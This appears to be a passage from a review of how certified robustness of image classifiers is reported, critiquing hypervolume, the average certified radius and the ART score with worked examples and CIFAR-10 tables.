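Hypervolume works well for guiding the search because any network that extends the front increases it. It is less reliable for comparing methods because their ranking can depend on the reference point. The table uses the three IBP and three MTL-IBP networks that Kaulen and colleagues list for 8/255.

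| Reference point (clean, certified) | IBP | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, 0% | 0.2147 | 0.2087 |
| 50%, 30% | 0.0022 | 0.0035 |

With a reference point of zero, IBP is ahead because one of its networks has 62.20% clean accuracy. That network certifies only 28.33% of images, so it adds no area when the reference point requires 30% certified accuracy, and MTL-IBP is then well ahead. These areas are only illustrative, since the full fronts contain more networks. But they show that choosing a reference point means deciding which trade-offs matter, a decision that using a single score was supposed to avoid.

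### The case against the average certified radius

The average certified radius (ACR) summarises one network's whole curve of certified accuracy against radius, rather than a frontier. Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using it for randomized smoothing. Of the 13 papers they reviewed from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024, ten claimed the best results so far with a modified base network. Seven of these ten relied on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

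Their simplest objection is that a useless classifier can have a high ACR. Take a constant classifier that always predicts "cat" on a test set with ten equally common classes. It is right on 10% of images. Noise never changes its answer, so with 100,000 noisy copies per image, every cat has the largest possible certified radius, $3.81\sigma$. The other images have radius zero, so

$$\text{ACR} = 0.1 \times 3.81\sigma = 0.381\sigma.$$

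The next table compares this with the CIFAR-10 networks of Mohapatra and colleagues.

| $\sigma$ | ACR, trained network | ACR, constant classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 1.50 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 2.00 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| 3.00 | 0.32 | 1.14 |

At $\sigma = 1.5$ and above, the constant classifier has the higher ACR. Above about $\sigma = 2.2$, its ACR exceeds 0.844, the highest in Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison.

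Sun and colleagues prove that a constant classifier can reach any ACR if the number of noisy copies is large enough. At a fixed noise level this is mostly of theoretical interest, because with $\sigma = 1$ the constant classifier would need about $4 \times 10^{17}$ copies per image to reach an ACR of 0.844. Researchers also usually compare ACRs at the same noise level, typically up to 1, where the constant classifier scores clearly lower. A useless classifier can therefore have a high ACR, but this doesn't invalidate the published comparisons.

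The ranking can also change with the number of noisy copies of each image, which is a more practical problem. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers at $\sigma = 1$ on a dataset with two equally common classes. One always predicts the same class, and the other correctly classifies 90% of the noisy copies of every image.

| Noisy copies | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, 90% right on every image |
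|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The lead changes twice. With 100,000 copies, the constant classifier has an average certified radius (ACR) of about 1.9 and the other has at most 1.28, even though the constant classifier is right on only half of the images and the other is right on all of them.

### Easy images and hard images

Sun and colleagues also argue that ACR favours images that are already easy. If the base network is right on a share $p$ of an image's noisy copies, the certified radius is $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, and its slope is

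$$\frac{dR}{dp} = \sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\;e^{R^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

The slope of the radius with respect to $p$ is about $2.5\sigma$ at $p = 0.5$ and about $3{,}600\sigma$ at the cut-off. Raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds $0.76\sigma$ to the radius. For an image that the network misclassifies, $p$ would have to rise to about 0.78 for the same gain, and raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 would add nothing.

The steep slope doesn't prove that ACR is easier to raise on easy images, because the last fraction of a percent may be very hard to gain. Sun and colleagues acknowledged this and tested it. They started with ordinary training with Gaussian noise and made three changes. After an initial phase, they discarded the training images with low $p$. They then showed the network images with large certified radii more often, and searched for noise that causes errors on images it usually gets right. The table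 shows results on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.5$. CAT-RS is the earlier method with the highest ACR.

| Training | ACR | Clean | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| Only discarding hard images | 0.627 | 68.4% | 49.5% | 29.0% | 13.0% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| All three changes | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

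With all three changes, the network matches the best earlier ACR, but its clean accuracy is nine points lower than with Gaussian training. On ImageNet, the same changes reproduced 85% to 97% of the best earlier methods' gain in ACR. Those methods also concentrate on easy images. For images that the network classifies correctly on more than half of their noisy copies, the average gradient under CAT-RS is about four times as large as for the rest. Under Gaussian training, it is less than half as large as for the rest.

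The result for discarding alone is weaker evidence against ACR. Discarding raised certified accuracy at every tested radius above zero and barely changed clean accuracy, so a table of certified accuracy by radius would also have favoured it. The trade-off appears with the full combination, which gains certified accuracy at large radii but loses it at small ones. ACR adds these gains and losses together, so it can't show that some images have lost all protection. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that has a high ACR but never learns certain difficult faces.

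### What to report instead of ACR

For a fixed number of noisy copies, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels. The resulting curve is an envelope over several networks, so readers also need to know which network each value comes from.

If the number of copies varies, they recommend reporting the distribution of $p$ over the test set. One network is clearly better if, for every threshold from 0.5 to 1, it has a larger share of images with $p$ above that threshold. At a fixed noise level, the distribution contains the same information as the accuracy-radius curve, because each value of $p$ corresponds to exactly one radius. Its advantage is that readers can estimate the curve for more or fewer copies. Like the curve, it doesn't show which network is better overall when each is better over part of the range.

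ACR still has a clear meaning if all radii matter equally, because it equals the area under the curve. It is therefore reasonable to report ACR alongside the curve, though it is a poor substitute for it. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made real progress, since newer methods certify more images at large radii.

The objections are weaker for deterministic methods, where there are no noisy copies and researchers usually cap the radius. With ten balanced classes, a constant classifier certified with IBP has an ACR equal to 10% of the cap, while the trained networks in *Adaptive Certified Training* reach about 40% on CIFAR-10.

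But the cap can also change the ranking. Networks A and B from the section on curve shapes have ACRs of 3.4 and 4.0. Capping the radii at 2 reduces these to 1.4 and 1.0, which puts A ahead.

### The accuracy-robustness trade-off score

*Adaptive Certified Training* combines clean accuracy and ACR in a single number, the accuracy-robustness trade-off (ART) score:

$$\text{ART} = \sqrt{\text{clean accuracy} \times \text{ACR}}.$$

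The score uses a geometric mean so that the units of the ACR don't affect the ranking. Multiplying every radius by 4 doubles every score. An ordinary average would give robustness more influence when the radii were in smaller units. This argument doesn't apply to a change of cap, which cuts off some radii and leaves others alone.

The score counts clean accuracy twice, because misclassified images already lower the ACR. Let $C$ be clean accuracy and $\bar R$ the mean certified radius of the correctly classified images. Then $\text{ACR} = C\bar R$, and

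$$\text{ART} = \sqrt{C \cdot C\bar R} = C\sqrt{\bar R}.$$

A 10% relative increase in clean accuracy therefore raises the score by 10% if $\bar R$ stays the same, while a 10% increase in $\bar R$ raises it by only about 5%. This helps methods that improve clean accuracy, which the paper's own method is designed to do.

On CIFAR-10, giving the clean loss 80% of the weight in Fast-IBP raises the ART score from 44.91 to 50.49, but certified accuracy at 8/255 falls by 11 points. A developer who needs guarantees at 8/255 would therefore choose the network with the lower score. SABR has the highest ACR in the comparison, but its ART score is only 47.14 because its clean accuracy is lower.

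The score is still useful for picking a default network from a front when someone has no particular radius in mind. Papers should report clean accuracy and ACR next to it, since many different pairs of these values give the same score.

### When one radius is enough

Reporting results at one standard radius lets researchers compare a new method with years of earlier work, and it stops authors from choosing whichever radius makes their method look best. It also takes much less compute than reporting results at many radii, except for Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing, which give the whole curve of certified accuracy against radius at once.

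Reporting a single radius is also the right choice if the application sets that radius. Suppose a camera's sensor can change each pixel value by at most 2/255, and the system must be provably stable against such changes. Then it doesn't matter if a network's certified accuracy collapses just past 2/255. But the standard benchmark radii rarely have such a justification. Risse and colleagues found no reason for them in the literature other than convention.

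Even at a fixed radius, one configuration per method is usually too few, because the developer still has to trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy. Three networks from the frontier, one at each end and one in the middle, would show most of the trade-off. Kaulen and colleagues list their configurations in this way. A paper limited to one network per method can at least state what the tuning maximised, how many configurations were tried and which images were used to choose between them.
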